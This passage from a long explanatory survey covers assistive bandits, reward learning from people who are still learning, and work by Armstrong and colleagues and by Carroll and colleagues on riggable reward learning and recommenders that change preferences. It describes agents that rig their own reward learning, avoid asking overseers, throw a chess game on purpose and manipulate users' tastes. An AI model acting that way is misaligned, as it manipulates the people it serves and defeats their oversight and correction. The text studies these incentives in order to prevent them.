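With probability 0.2, the first bowl is a failure. His average for soup is now 0, so he goes back to the sandwich. Eating sandwiches teaches him nothing about soup, so that average never changes and he never asks for soup again. He loses 0.3 a day from then on. The probability that he gives up on soup is at least 0.2, because a good first bowl followed by several bad ones could put him off too. Giving up on an option before trying it enough is called under-exploration.

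Proposition 4 pairs a greedy learner with the robot that copies the most frequent request. After a few days the sandwich leads the count, and from then on Omar asks for it and the robot serves it, so neither can learn anything new about soup. The proof has the same two steps. There is a positive probability that the person and the robot both settle on the known option in the same round, and once they do, they stay there forever. In the example, the average expected loss can never fall below 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 a day, so the pair is inconsistent. The robot would also block Omar's most likely way out, which is to ask for soup on a whim. If he did so a year later, the robot would overrule him because the sandwich would have hundreds more requests.

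Proposition 1 holds because independent mistakes cancel out over time, but a learner's mistakes don't, since each one affects what the person tries next and therefore what they can learn.

Proposition 2 gives a remedy that assumes only that the person asks most often for the dish with the best average so far, with some random variation. The robot reserves certain days for each dish and serves it on those days whatever the person asks for. These days become rarer over time but never stop. On all other days, the robot serves the most frequent request. Because the person tries every dish an unlimited number of times, their averages approach the true values and their requests come to favour the best dish. The reserved days make up a shrinking share of the total, so the average loss from them goes to zero.

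For example, the robot could serve soup on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. By day 100, Omar will have had ten bowls. Even if the first was a failure, there is about a 91% chance that his average for soup is above 0.5. If it is, he will start asking for soup, although a robot that gives old requests as much weight as new ones may keep making sandwiches for months. The proposition is only about the long run, and in the meantime Omar will sometimes get soup he didn't ask for.

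### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

The robot can do better with a person who is worse at learning. Proposition 5 shows this with a simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift. Each lunch is either a success or a failure. After a success, the person asks for the same dish again, and after a failure they switch to another at random.

Someone who does this alone never settles on one meal. Suppose the sandwich succeeds half the time instead of always being worth 0.5. Omar switches away from the soup one time in five and from the sandwich half the time, so in the long run he eats soup on five days out of seven. He keeps losing about 0.09 a day, no matter how much experience he has.

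But the robot can reconstruct every reward from his requests. If it served soup yesterday, the soup was a success if he asks for it again today and a failure if he asks for anything else. The robot can therefore run the best available bandit strategy itself, treating his requests as reviews of the last meal rather than as orders. Together, they have the same regret as an ideal player who sees the rewards directly.

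A greedy learner is harder to read, because once his averages have settled he asks for the same dish whether the last one was good or bad. More generally, by Proposition 6, the robot can identify the best of $N$ options with an error rate of at most $f$ only if the person's requests carry at least $(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$ bits of information about which option is best. With four dishes and a 5% error rate, that is 0.9 bits. The person can't provide this information without having tried the dishes, so a robot that always serves its current best guess may never receive it.

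### Simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas in simulations with four options and 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of 1 or 0, with a success rate drawn at random. For each type of learner, they trained a neural network to act as the robot. They could use the simulated rewards to improve the network during training, but the network's only inputs were the requests and its own choices. They also trained a robot to help someone who already knows the best option and picks it except for occasional random slips. The table shows how much total reward each learner gained or lost over the 50 rounds, compared with having no robot.

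| Simulated learner | Robot trained for this learner | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks an option as often as it seems likely to be best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (gives a bonus to uncertain options) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to ideal) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

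Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most from help, which brought its regret to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. Across twelve variants of the learners, those whose first five requests carried more information about the best option tended to have lower regret when assisted, with a correlation of −0.82. When the robot made the wrong assumption, every learner except upper credible limit did worse than with no help. The Gittins learner did slightly worse even when the robot made the right assumption, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training. It also had very little room to improve.

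In a separate test of the inverse bandit, the researchers estimated the rewards from five choices made by a greedy learner. When they assumed the learner already knew the best option, their estimate was worse than the one they had before seeing any choices.

A model of learning can be worse than none. The robot trained for the greedy learner helped all four imperfect learners, but the one trained for the Gittins learner hurt every type except upper credible limit. No real people took part, and nobody knows which of these strategies, if any, describes how people choose.

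The benefit can also be small when the person's difficulty isn't a lack of exploration. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated a person who overweights losses and small probabilities. Their robot could see which kind of outcome followed each choice, but not how much the person valued it. When the risky option was better, the robot's help raised the average return from 82.0 to 84.1, a difference that just missed statistical significance. An unbiased player earned 100.4. When the safe option was better, the person's caution happened to favor it, and the robot's corrections lowered the return from 161.4 to 159.2.

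### Explore, observe, then exploit

In another version of Chan and colleagues' simulations, the robot goes first in each round and either chooses for the person or lets the person choose. It learns about the person's preferences only when the person chooses, so it must give up its turn to learn.

The trained robot usually went through three phases. It first tried the options evenly on the person's behalf, so they could learn what each was like. Then it let them choose and watched what they picked. For the remaining rounds, it picked the option they seemed to like best. With Omar, it might cook a different lunch every day for two weeks, let him order for a week, and then mostly make his favourite. A robot trained for someone who already knew the best option skipped the first phase.

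Watching Omar's choices is a poor way to start learning what he likes if he has tried few foods, though many designers would probably start there because it seems more respectful. If the only soup he has eaten was bad, a week of watching will suggest that he loves sandwiches. His choices become good evidence after he has tried enough foods to compare them.

### Commuters who hadn't found their best route

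A robot that explores on someone's behalf is useful only if people explore too little on their own. The listeners in Lévy-Garboua and colleagues' music experiment explored quite a lot, but they had almost nothing to lose from each choice. People may explore less with habits they repeat every working day.

In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used a strike on the London Underground to test whether commuters had already found their best routes. On 5 and 6 February 2014, the strike closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of the time, so many commuters had to find another way to work. The economists used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before, during and after the strike. If these commuters already had their best routes, they should have gone back to them once the stations reopened.

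Most commuters went back to their old route after the strike, but some kept a new one. Among people who had made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike, those who travelled differently during it were 5.4 percentage points more likely to have switched by the end of the following week than those who didn't. One commuter who usually started from Sydenham tried another station during the strike, alternated between the two for a while, and then settled on the new one. That looks more like learning than a new habit formed in two days.

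The 5.4 figure may be somewhat too high because it comes from comparing people by what they did during the strike, and people who change their route more readily may also be more likely to keep the change. When the economists instead compared people whose usual stations closed with people whose stations stayed open, the difference was 2.6 points. They think this estimate is too low because it misses people who normally changed trains at a closed station. By either estimate, a noticeable minority had been overlooking a route they preferred.

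Disrupted commuters later saved about 20 seconds per trip on average, including those who went back to their old route. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorted distances more. This suggests that people had been missing information.

Many of the commuters probably expected too little from trying a new route, rather than sensibly deciding that the search wasn't worth the trouble. Larcom and colleagues estimate that saving 40 seconds a day for four years is worth about £380. A well-informed commuter would refuse to try the most promising alternative even once only if a single day's trial cost more than that. The estimate relies on research into how commuting affects life satisfaction, and on average gains that commuters could not have known in advance, but it still seems unlikely that one unfamiliar journey costs anyone £380.

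The strike did by accident what the robot in Proposition 2 does on purpose. While it lasted, it added an average of 4.5 minutes to each disrupted traveller's trip, though the economists estimated that the time saved later outweighed this. The commuters learned which route best gave them the quick and tolerable journey they had presumably wanted all along.

### Mistaking means for ends

When Omar first asks for the soup, he may be trying it to find out whether he likes it, rather than because he expects to. A robot that counts the request as a sign of liking mistakes a means for an end, and it can make the same mistake about many other choices people make.

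*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. The paper distinguishes the reward of a state, which is how good it is in itself, from its value, which also includes the rewards it leads to. People choose partly by value, but the usual methods treat their choices as evidence of reward alone.

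The paper uses a three-state model to prove that even a slight confusion of the two can be disastrous. Suppose, for example, that an ordinary day at home is worth 0, a day of packing −1, and a day's holiday 100. After each holiday, an average of 98 ordinary days pass before the next chance to go. Someone who takes every chance has, on average, one packing day and one holiday in every 100 days, which averages 0.99 a day.

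Suppose an assistant sees people choose to pack and concludes that packing is worth 5. By its estimate, 100 days of the normal cycle are worth 105, or 1.05 a day, while packing every day is worth 5 a day. An assistant that maximises this reward will have its owner pack every day and never leave. The true average reward is then −1 a day, the worst possible result. In this model, that happens only when the best state is hard to return to and some unpleasant state that leads to it is easy to stay in.

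Marklund and colleagues also show that standard reward learning can produce this confusion. They apply it to a simulated person who compares single steps by their immediate reward plus the best future reward that can follow. With unlimited data, the learned reward differs from the value function only by a constant. When the person compares longer sequences of steps, the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value.

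Something similar has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the learned reward was high for getting close to the goal. Marklund and colleagues worry that an AI therapist could likewise keep a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder doing short, easy exercises in resisting a compulsion, since a cured patient would no longer generate reward. The therapist example is hypothetical, and they leave the question of how often the problem occurs in practice to future work.

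Unlike Omar, Alice knows what she wants, but both people's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their preferences. An assistant has to model those beliefs to learn anything reliable about their preferences.

### Assistants for people who can't yet say what they want

Later work has relaxed some of Chan and colleagues' assumptions, especially the one that the robot knows how the person learns. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) shows that early exploration can reveal how much a learner values even the options they end up rejecting, if the observer knows what kind of bandit algorithm the learner follows. Without that knowledge, choices may reveal little beyond the learner's favourite, as in the film example from Abdel Sadek and colleagues. They also show that an observer can recover the full reward function if the learner's estimates converge on the truth and the learner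 keeps choosing inferior options at a rate that reflects how good they seem. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies an observer who sees neither the rewards nor the exact learning rule, and notes that even biased estimates can help a second learner do better at the same task.

Recommenders face a harder version of the problem, because users can turn their suggestions down. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) consider a user who learns from the suggestions she accepts, rejects those that are clearly worse, and never reports how much she liked anything. The system can still find her best option, but the number of interactions it needs grows in proportion to $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance that it picks the wrong one. Reducing that chance from 10% to 1% takes about ten times as many interactions, compared with roughly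 twice as many if the system could see her rewards.

An assistant may also have to choose between helping now and teaching. Noti and Donahue (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model an algorithm that selects which information a person sees before making a judgement, as when an AI recommends diagnostic tests to a doctor. The doctor may not yet appreciate the importance of the most informative test, in which case recommending it leads to worse diagnoses until she learns. The more weight the algorithm gives to future outcomes, the more it picks informative tests.

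Much of the newest work concerns shopping assistants. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, point out that someone who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a hiking boot, can't answer a question about it. They had 25 people imagine buying a sweater and asked them about ten of its features. Everyone was unsure about at least one. People could state a preference 85% of the time after asking to see examples, and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

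They then tested how well language models advise simulated shoppers of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6, since overtaken by newer models, found the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to help the shopper work them out in conversation. None of the five models scored above 56% in any product category. The models mostly asked questions, like the robot that starts by watching, and none volunteered technical explanations. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%, because the shoppers learned about features they hadn't considered.

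*AcCoRD* (2026), a similar test for shopping and travel, includes preferences that the user has only after the assistant mentions something relevant. One shopper doesn't know that running shoes can have carbon-fibre plates, and wants them as soon as the assistant describes a pair. Such preferences were among the hardest to satisfy. The best model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, met all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time.

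Both papers describe these preferences as constructed or formed by the user during the conversation. But in Saracay and colleagues' test, each simulated shopper has a target item from the start, and its features determine every preference the shopper can develop. In *AcCoRD*, the simulated user's instructions already include the wish for a particular option, to be revealed only if the assistant mentions that option. The simulated users are therefore discovering existing preferences, though a real shopper in the same conversation might be forming new ones.

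### When the soup itself changes him

Chan and colleagues introduce their model by saying that people's preferences change with experience, but in the model only the person's estimates and choices change. The program draws the true rewards once, before the first round, and nothing the person or robot does can alter them.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let preferences vary from round to round in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, but they assume the person always knows their current preference. Their main results also require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round, so the assistant can't affect it. They prove fundamental limits on how well any assistant can learn to help if later preferences can depend on earlier interactions.

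The proof of Proposition 2 also depends on a fixed reward. It works because Omar's average for soup approaches its true worth to him, which must stay the same while he eats. Suppose soup was worth 0.3 to him at first, and each bowl made him like it a little more, until it was worth 0.8. There would then be no single best option to measure regret against, since the sandwich was better at first and soup became better later. The robot would serve its scheduled bowls, Omar would begin to ask for soup, and the robot would wrongly conclude that he had liked it all along.

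## A child who learns what to want by asking a parent

The robot gave Omar a taste for soup by accident, because it was following a schedule. But an agent has a motive to influence what it learns about people's wishes when its score depends on what it learns and some wishes are easier to satisfy than others. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines this motive in agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. Developers usually do these things at different stages. If both happen at once, the agent can optimise the person's feedback too.

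The running example is a child, here called Nora, who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. She asks one of her parents and takes the answer as final, so from then on she wants whichever career the parent named. Nora represents the AI system, and the parent represents the person teaching it. Banking is the easier career, and would give her a reward of 10 if she wanted to be a banker. Medicine is hard, and would give her a reward of only 1 if she wanted to be a doctor.

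### One rule and three sets of beliefs

Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as any rule that takes the full history of the agent's actions and observations and returns a reward function, or probabilities for several. Under Nora's rule, she adopts the banker reward function if either parent answers "banker" and the doctor reward function if either answers "doctor". This rule stays the same in everything that follows, but whether it counts as proper learning depends on what she believes her parents will say.

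A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't alter. Formally, each possible world $\mu$ must come with fixed probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$ for the reward functions, such that after any history $h$

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $P(\mu \mid h)$ is the agent's belief that it is in world $\mu$, given the history $h$. The history therefore matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in. Suppose Nora thinks her parents have already agreed on a career for her, and that it is equally likely to be either of the two careers. The career is then settled in each of the two possible worlds, and asking either parent tells her which world she is in.

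A process is unriggable if the agent can't push the result in any direction on average. Whatever policy $\pi$ it follows, the expected reward function must be the same:

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid h] \quad \text{is equal for all } \pi$$

This must also hold from any point partway through the history. For Nora, it means her chance of ending up wanting to be a banker is the same whichever parent she asks. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, Armstrong relates the condition to conservation of expected evidence, the principle that you can't expect evidence to move your beliefs in a particular direction before you've seen it. If someone has tossed a coin and you haven't seen it, deciding to look leaves the chance of heads at one half, but deciding to turn it to heads yourself makes heads certain.

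Now suppose Nora thinks each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Her chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent she asks, so the process is unriggable, but it is still influenceable. Consider the world in which her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor". If Nora asks her mother and hears "banker", her rule makes her certain that banker is right. She could be in that world, so banker must be the right answer there. If she asks her father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning makes doctor the right answer there. Both can't be right, so that world contains no fact about what Nora should want until she picks a parent.

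Finally, suppose Nora knows for certain that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor". The process is now riggable. She asks her mother, because wanting to be a banker will get her 10 and wanting to be a doctor will get her 1. Armstrong and colleagues deny that this is learning, since she chooses her career by choosing whom to ask.

| What Nora believes | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Her learning process |
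|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal chance | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey draws an analogy with medical trials. An uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient, and an unriggable one is like a treatment whose average effect is zero. When the parents answer independently, asking the other parent changes Nora's career in half of the possible worlds, but it makes her a doctor as often as it makes her a banker.

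### Why a zero average is not enough

Finding one parent's diary before asking can upset this balance, as *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (Armstrong, 2021) shows. If the mother's diary shows that she favours banking, Nora can get 10 for certain by asking her. Asking her father still has an even chance of either answer, so it is worth only 5.5 on average. Learning a true fact has made the process riggable. If the parents had agreed beforehand, the mother's diary would also have revealed the father's answer, and Nora would still have gained nothing by choosing between them. Armstrong concludes that a process that stays unriggable as new information comes in is also uninfluenceable.

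Even without a diary, an agent can swap the goals that an unriggable process assigns. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides its side and its goal. Heads means it plays white and is rewarded if white wins, and tails means the same for black. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals but not the sides. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded when its opponent wins. Losing is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and loses on purpose. The test for rigging measures only how likely each goal is, not whether the agent's goal matches its side.

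Armstrong and colleagues also prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that produces the same optimal behaviour, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. In the 2021 post, the uninfluenceable equivalent of Nora's independent parents is a ghost that has a view about her career and possesses whichever parent she asks. Nora can't alter the ghost's view, and her chances of hearing each answer are the same as before. The theorem offers limited reassurance because it also covers the chess player, so some uninfluenceable process must also lead an agent to throw the game. The extra worlds it relies on can also be impossible, such as one where how a coin lands depends on a choice the agent made earlier.

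Riggable processes are worse, because they can lead an agent to accept less reward by every standard it might adopt. Suppose that Nora's mother charges a fee of 1 for her advice, and that Nora knows her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor". She asks her mother and gets 10 − 1 = 9, instead of the 1 she would get after asking her father. But the choice of parent here changes each function's score only by the fee. On the banker function, asking her mother scores 9 and asking her father scores 10. On the doctor function, the scores are 0 and 1. So Nora would have done better to ask her father, whichever career she was meant to want.

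Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never does it. A riggable process doesn't always lead to it, but one can always make it do so by replacing the candidate reward functions with suitable others and leaving the rest of the process unchanged.

Nora calculates correctly. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (Armstrong, 2020) shows that rigging is the same as maximising a single compound reward function. Nora's would be "banker reward if a parent said banker, doctor reward if a parent said doctor". Some sensible goals have the same form. A medical system might get its reward for operating if the patient consents and for not operating if the patient refuses. If the operation would help, the system has a reason to seek consent, which it may get by explaining the benefits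 or by frightening the patient. Armstrong regards defining acceptable persuasion and genuine consent as the fundamental problem. The repair that made Ruth's taste part of the state has the same difficulty.

### Asking, and refusing to ask, in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues illustrated these faults with a simulated agent in a grid four squares wide and three high. The father is one square west of the agent's start and the mother is two squares east. Money lies just north of the start and a stethoscope just south. The money is worth 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and every turn subtracts 0.1. The agent gives each function a probability of one half until it reaches a parent. The first parent it reaches tells it which function is correct.

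The researchers trained the agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. The standard agent used Nora's rule. The counterfactual agent took as correct whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. The researchers based both agents' true scores on the mother's answer.

| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Score by its own estimate | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
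|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Asks the mother, then comes back for the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The answers are independent | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, on either career with equal chance | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

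When the parents disagree, the standard agent already knows that its mother will say "banker". But its rule counts only answers it has heard, so it takes five turns to walk to her and back, even though the money is one step away. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking either of them. If it asked its father, it would become a would-be doctor and collect 0.7. If it asks nobody, it can credit itself with half the value of the money, minus 0.1 for the step, even though the money is worth nothing by the standard both parents would have given it. In the original example, Nora would have nothing to rig if she believed both parents would give the same answer. The agent in the grid can still rig the process because it also has the option of not asking.

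When the parents' answers are independent, the agent asks its father because he is nearer. Half the time his answer matches the mother's, and the agent averages 5.2. The other half of the time, the agent follows the wrong instruction and loses 0.3 for its three turns, so its true average is 2.45.

That last result counts as a fault only because the researchers decided that the mother, not the father, is right. The refusal to ask is more serious, since neither parent would approve of it. The researchers built each grid to bring out a particular fault, so the experiments don't show how often trained systems behave this way. They do show that ordinary trial-and-error learning finds these strategies without anyone programming the agent to avoid questions.

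### Using the answer that would have been given

The counterfactual agent follows a method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$, such as going straight to the mother or doing nothing. For every possible world, the agent works out what would have happened under the default policy and applies the original rule to that history:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

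The agent's real actions don't appear on the right-hand side. They can help it find out which world it is in, but they can't change that world's reward function.

Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. Suppose you tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can find out which function it is but can't change it. If you tell it to maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the function itself. You can prevent this by telling it to maximise the function the envelope would have contained in an hour if you had never turned the agent on. It can still write its own function, but doing so gives it no information about which function would have been there otherwise.

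An uninfluenceable learning process can still give the wrong answer. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI is trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death, and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. Asking a random guard immediately and accepting his answer counts as proper learning, even though he may be the liar. The process becomes riggable if the AI instead investigates until it is sure which guard is honest and accepts only that guard's answer, though this sounds more sensible. If the honest guard is likely to say "cake" and death is easier to supply, the AI can stop investigating just short of certainty, or force the guard to change his answer. The counterfactual version uses the answer the honest guard would have given if the AI had asked him immediately.

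Ryan Carey and colleagues used a similar idea to design a recommender that chooses posts by predicting what users would click if their opinions hadn't changed. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) examines this design, and in a comment on the paper, the AI safety researcher Koen Holtman gives an example in which the design works. A site suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one he doesn't click. He has a 50% chance of clicking on any post about cats. He has a 40% chance of clicking on a first post about pandas, but once he has read one, he will click on every panda post that follows. Five cat posts get about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so a recommender that maximises clicks picks pandas. A recommender that ignores the change in the user's opinion predicts only 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it picks cats.

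That is a good result if the site was trying to get him hooked, but he misses something worthwhile if he would have been glad to discover pandas. The design also removes only the site's incentive to change his opinions, so the site will still change them if every available post does so. Holtman adds that an accurate model of someone's original opinions would be hard to build from past clicks alone.

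A deeper problem, Armstrong and Gorman argue, is that a person's opinions may change together with other things the system uses to predict behaviour. They give the example of a mobile game that matches new players against stronger opponents carrying expensive weapons, so that the losers will want to buy those weapons. The suggested remedy is to predict what a player would buy given their original ranking of the weapons, leaving everything else as it is. Suppose that a sword and an expensive mace are equally good. Losing to someone with a mace makes a new player overrate maces, but it also teaches the player how to use one. The system never sees a player who has learned to use a mace without also coming to overrate maces, so it may attribute the purchases to skill. Restoring the original ranking would then not change its predictions, and it would continue to push the mace.

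Something similar would probably happen with Ruth, whose liking for opera may have grown along with her skill as a listener. To work out what she would choose with her old taste and her new skill, an assistant would have to imagine a person it has never observed. Armstrong and colleagues' method replaces the agent's whole policy, not just one opinion, so it doesn't need to separate taste from skill. But Armstrong and Gorman are unsure whether even that imagined change is independent of everything else the agent considers.

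Later work has made the approach more general. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way for designers to mark some parts of the world as delicate, such as a person's preferences, and remove the agent's incentive to control them. The agent plans as if those parts followed some natural course that its actions don't affect. The paper compares several ways of choosing that course over many steps. One earlier proposal that fits this scheme is to learn a model of the person's preferences once and then freeze it. This removes the incentive to manipulate the person, but the agent will also miss any later change of mind, including one it didn't cause.

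### When there is no answer yet

The counterfactual method works well for discovery. If Nora's mother already has a firm view, or Omar already has a hidden liking for soup, the agent has a fact to find, and the method stops it from changing what it is supposed to learn.

Now suppose Nora's mother has never thought about careers. If Nora asked her tonight, she would say "banker". If Nora first took her to a hospital for a day, she would say "doctor" and have better reasons for it. If Nora lied to her about how miserable doctors are, she would say "banker" with great conviction. Her mother has no settled view, so her answer depends on what Nora does before asking. If the default policy is to ask tonight, the method gives "banker". It rightly excludes the answer the lie would produce, but it also excludes the answer the hospital visit would produce. Nora therefore gains nothing by arranging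 the visit, even though it would help her mother think.

This objection is weaker than it may look, because the default policy doesn't have to be doing nothing. In the grid, the default was to ask the mother. A designer could instead choose "visit the hospital, discuss it honestly, then ask", and the process would still be uninfluenceable as long as the designer fixed that default in advance. Good help is therefore possible if someone can specify it beforehand. When the default is doing nothing and it is applied to a person's own preferences, Carroll and colleagues call it an inaction baseline, meaning what would have happened to those preferences had the system done nothing. But whoever chooses the default also decides which experiences may shape the answer, and the definitions give no guidance on how to make that decision.

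Armstrong discusses this difficulty in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. He imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries, and an AI that knows they would become this person's favourite food after a few tries. It seems fine for the AI to persuade the person to try them, but clearly wrong to force heroin on someone, even though that person would also come to want it. Forbidding every change of preference would not work either, because it would prevent people from learning. A very capable AI might find little difference between arguing and forcing, since it could predict the result of both. Armstrong concludes that designers have to build in their own judgements about what separates the two cases.

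Armstrong wrote the post in reply to Rohin Shah, who had defended assistance games. In these models, a machine tries to maximise a reward function that the person knows but the machine doesn't. Shah answered that Armstrong had misunderstood his main point, that an optimal policy for such a game won't rig the learning process relative to the beliefs the game starts with. But he agreed that people learning new preferences is a challenge assistance games "don't even come close to addressing".

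Holtman, in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, doubts that the definitions protect people even when the reward function never changes. Suppose an agent's reward function counts how often its teacher smiles, and the agent is certain this function is correct. Nothing the agent does can alter the function, so the process is unriggable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Holtman would still like agents to be unriggable, but he calls this mathematical route "most likely a dead end" unless the model separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

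Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it "will almost certainly be riggable", because the agent's behaviour can affect what modifications they make. Designers therefore have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is a particular problem for values that are still forming, because a person who is learning what they care about will want to correct the system's instructions along the way, and the system could influence each correction.

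The paper suggests looking for compromise processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses the related problem of building agents that accept changes to their goals. It gives the agent an explicit choice between accepting and rejecting each update, and scores every action as if the agent had rejected the update, even if it accepted. The agent then gains nothing by rejecting the update, so people can keep correcting it. This scoring does not solve the separate problem that people's corrections may reflect views they picked up from the agent's earlier behaviour rather than considered views.

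## A recommender that can change what Bob wants

Nora could change what her mother said about careers, but the model represented her mother only through her answers. The dynamic reward model of Carroll and colleagues includes the person, who has several possible reward functions. The system's actions can move the person from one reward function to another, so a designer can ask which one the system should serve.

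The main example is Bob, who uses a recommender that can show him conspiracy videos. He doesn't want them, but watching one would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more.

### The parts of the model

A dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

As in an ordinary MDP, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the outside world and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of the system's actions. The new part is $\Theta$, the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything about the person that affects how they rate what happens, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each pair of next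 world state and next cognitive state, so an action can change the world, the person or both.

In this notation, any of a person's reward functions can assign a reward to any step, including steps the person experiences in a different cognitive state. For example, Bob's current reward function can assign a very low reward to watching a video next year, even if he would by then be a happy conspiracy theorist.

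The model includes only reachable cognitive states, meaning those that at least one policy has some chance of bringing about. It also assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. No real designer knows this, but Carroll and colleagues argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusions, because the difficulties they find remain even with perfect knowledge.

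They turn the inaction baseline into an inaction policy, which does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it makes any path their reward function might take more or less likely than it would be under the inaction policy.

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best under it influences the person. This definition is broader than steering because it includes side effects. For example, a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible might change people's preferences by accident, and this would count even though the change doesn't raise the system's score.

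What counts as "doing nothing" is often unclear for a real recommender, since a feed has to show something. Researchers studying how social media amplify content have used reverse chronological order, random posts, other recommenders and no platform at all as baselines. How much influence a system appears to have can depend on which baseline is used.

### Bob's two reward functions

Nothing in the outside world changes in Bob's case. At each step, the recommender either shows a conspiracy video or does nothing. A video makes Bob a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His ratings are:

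| | Do nothing | Show a conspiracy video |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Changed Bob | −100 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues chose these numbers by hand, as ratings that a reward-learning method might plausibly return if applied to Bob in each state.

A policy is optimal for a cognitive state if it earns the highest total when that state's reward function rates every step. The optimal policy for natural Bob is never to show a video, and the optimal policy for changed Bob is always to show one. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous when no policy is optimal for every reachable cognitive state:

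$$\bigcap_{\theta \in \Theta} \Pi^*_\theta = \varnothing$$

Here $\Pi^*_\theta$ is the set of policies optimal for $\theta$, and the formula means that these sets have no policy in common. A person's reward functions can differ without creating ambiguity. If changed Bob enjoyed everything twice as much as natural Bob but ranked the options the same way, one policy would be optimal for both.

When a case is ambiguous, the designer has to decide whose ratings count. Three simple choices differ only in the subscript on the reward function:

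$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}, \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}, \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}$$

Real-time reward evaluates each step using Bob's preferences when that step begins. Final reward evaluates every step using his preferences at the end, and initial reward uses his preferences at the start. If the recommender does nothing, Bob's preferences never change, and all three objectives give 10 per step. The table compares this with showing a video at every step.

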